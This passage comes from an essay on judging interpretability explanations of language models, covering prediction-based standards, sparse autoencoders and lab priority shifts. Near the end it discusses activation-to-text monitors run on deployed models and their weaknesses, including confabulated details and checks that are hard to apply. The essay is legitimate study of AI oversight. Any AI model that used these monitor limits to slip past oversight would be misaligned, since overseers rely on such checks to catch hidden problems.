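Judging explanations by their predictions lets people with different theories of understanding compete on equal terms. It also tests internal explanations that fit every familiar case, because a correct explanation should help someone make predictions they could not have made as well without it.

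The standard concerns researchers' predictions about a model, whereas Freeborn's condition concerns the model's predictions about its subject. One kind of prediction can succeed where the other fails, as with LOOK-UP, whose failures are easy to predict. A successful prediction about a model therefore supports the claim that it understands only if it was a prediction of success on unfamiliar cases that a shortcut could not solve.

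The result also depends on which new inputs the researchers choose. Among the bracket models, training settings gave the best forecasts under familiar conditions, while attention patterns did better under new ones. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one, which looks and weighs the same but responds differently to a magnet. Similarly, if two explanations of a model predict the same answers, a hundred successful forecasts give no reason to prefer either.

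Block's machine shows the limit of this approach. By construction, it would respond to every question as an intelligent person might, so predicting its answers could not distinguish it from an intelligent person. That hardly matters to someone deciding whether a system is reliable enough for a job. But one of the questions Friedman and Duede want research to answer is what people might owe to language models. If that depends on whether a model has a mind, predicting its answers may not be enough to answer the question.

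For most practical decisions, prediction is still the best of these standards, because both sides can see when a forecast is wrong. It works best when forecasters also say why they expect success and choose inputs that would prove them wrong if their explanation were false.

### What the laboratories do

Developers have moved towards judging internal methods by their usefulness, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in a progress update that Friedman and Duede cite, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Sparse autoencoders break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed to.

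Joshi and colleagues describe the wider movement, pragmatic interpretability, as improving methods against measurable goals instead of trying to explain behaviour from a model's internals. They treat it as a useful point of comparison but want researchers to state under what conditions success on those goals should carry over to real use.

Anthropic's interpretability team later announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text was proving more manageable. Tools of this kind are the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to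 be a primary line of defence.

Such a tool is worth using as a second check even without a full explanation of the model, because it may catch problems that don't show in the outputs. But a program that turns activations into fluent text could add plausible details, much as Liu's decoder computed the locations of objects itself. Comparing its reports with the model's later behaviour would catch some of these errors, though this is harder when a report concerns something the model never acts on.
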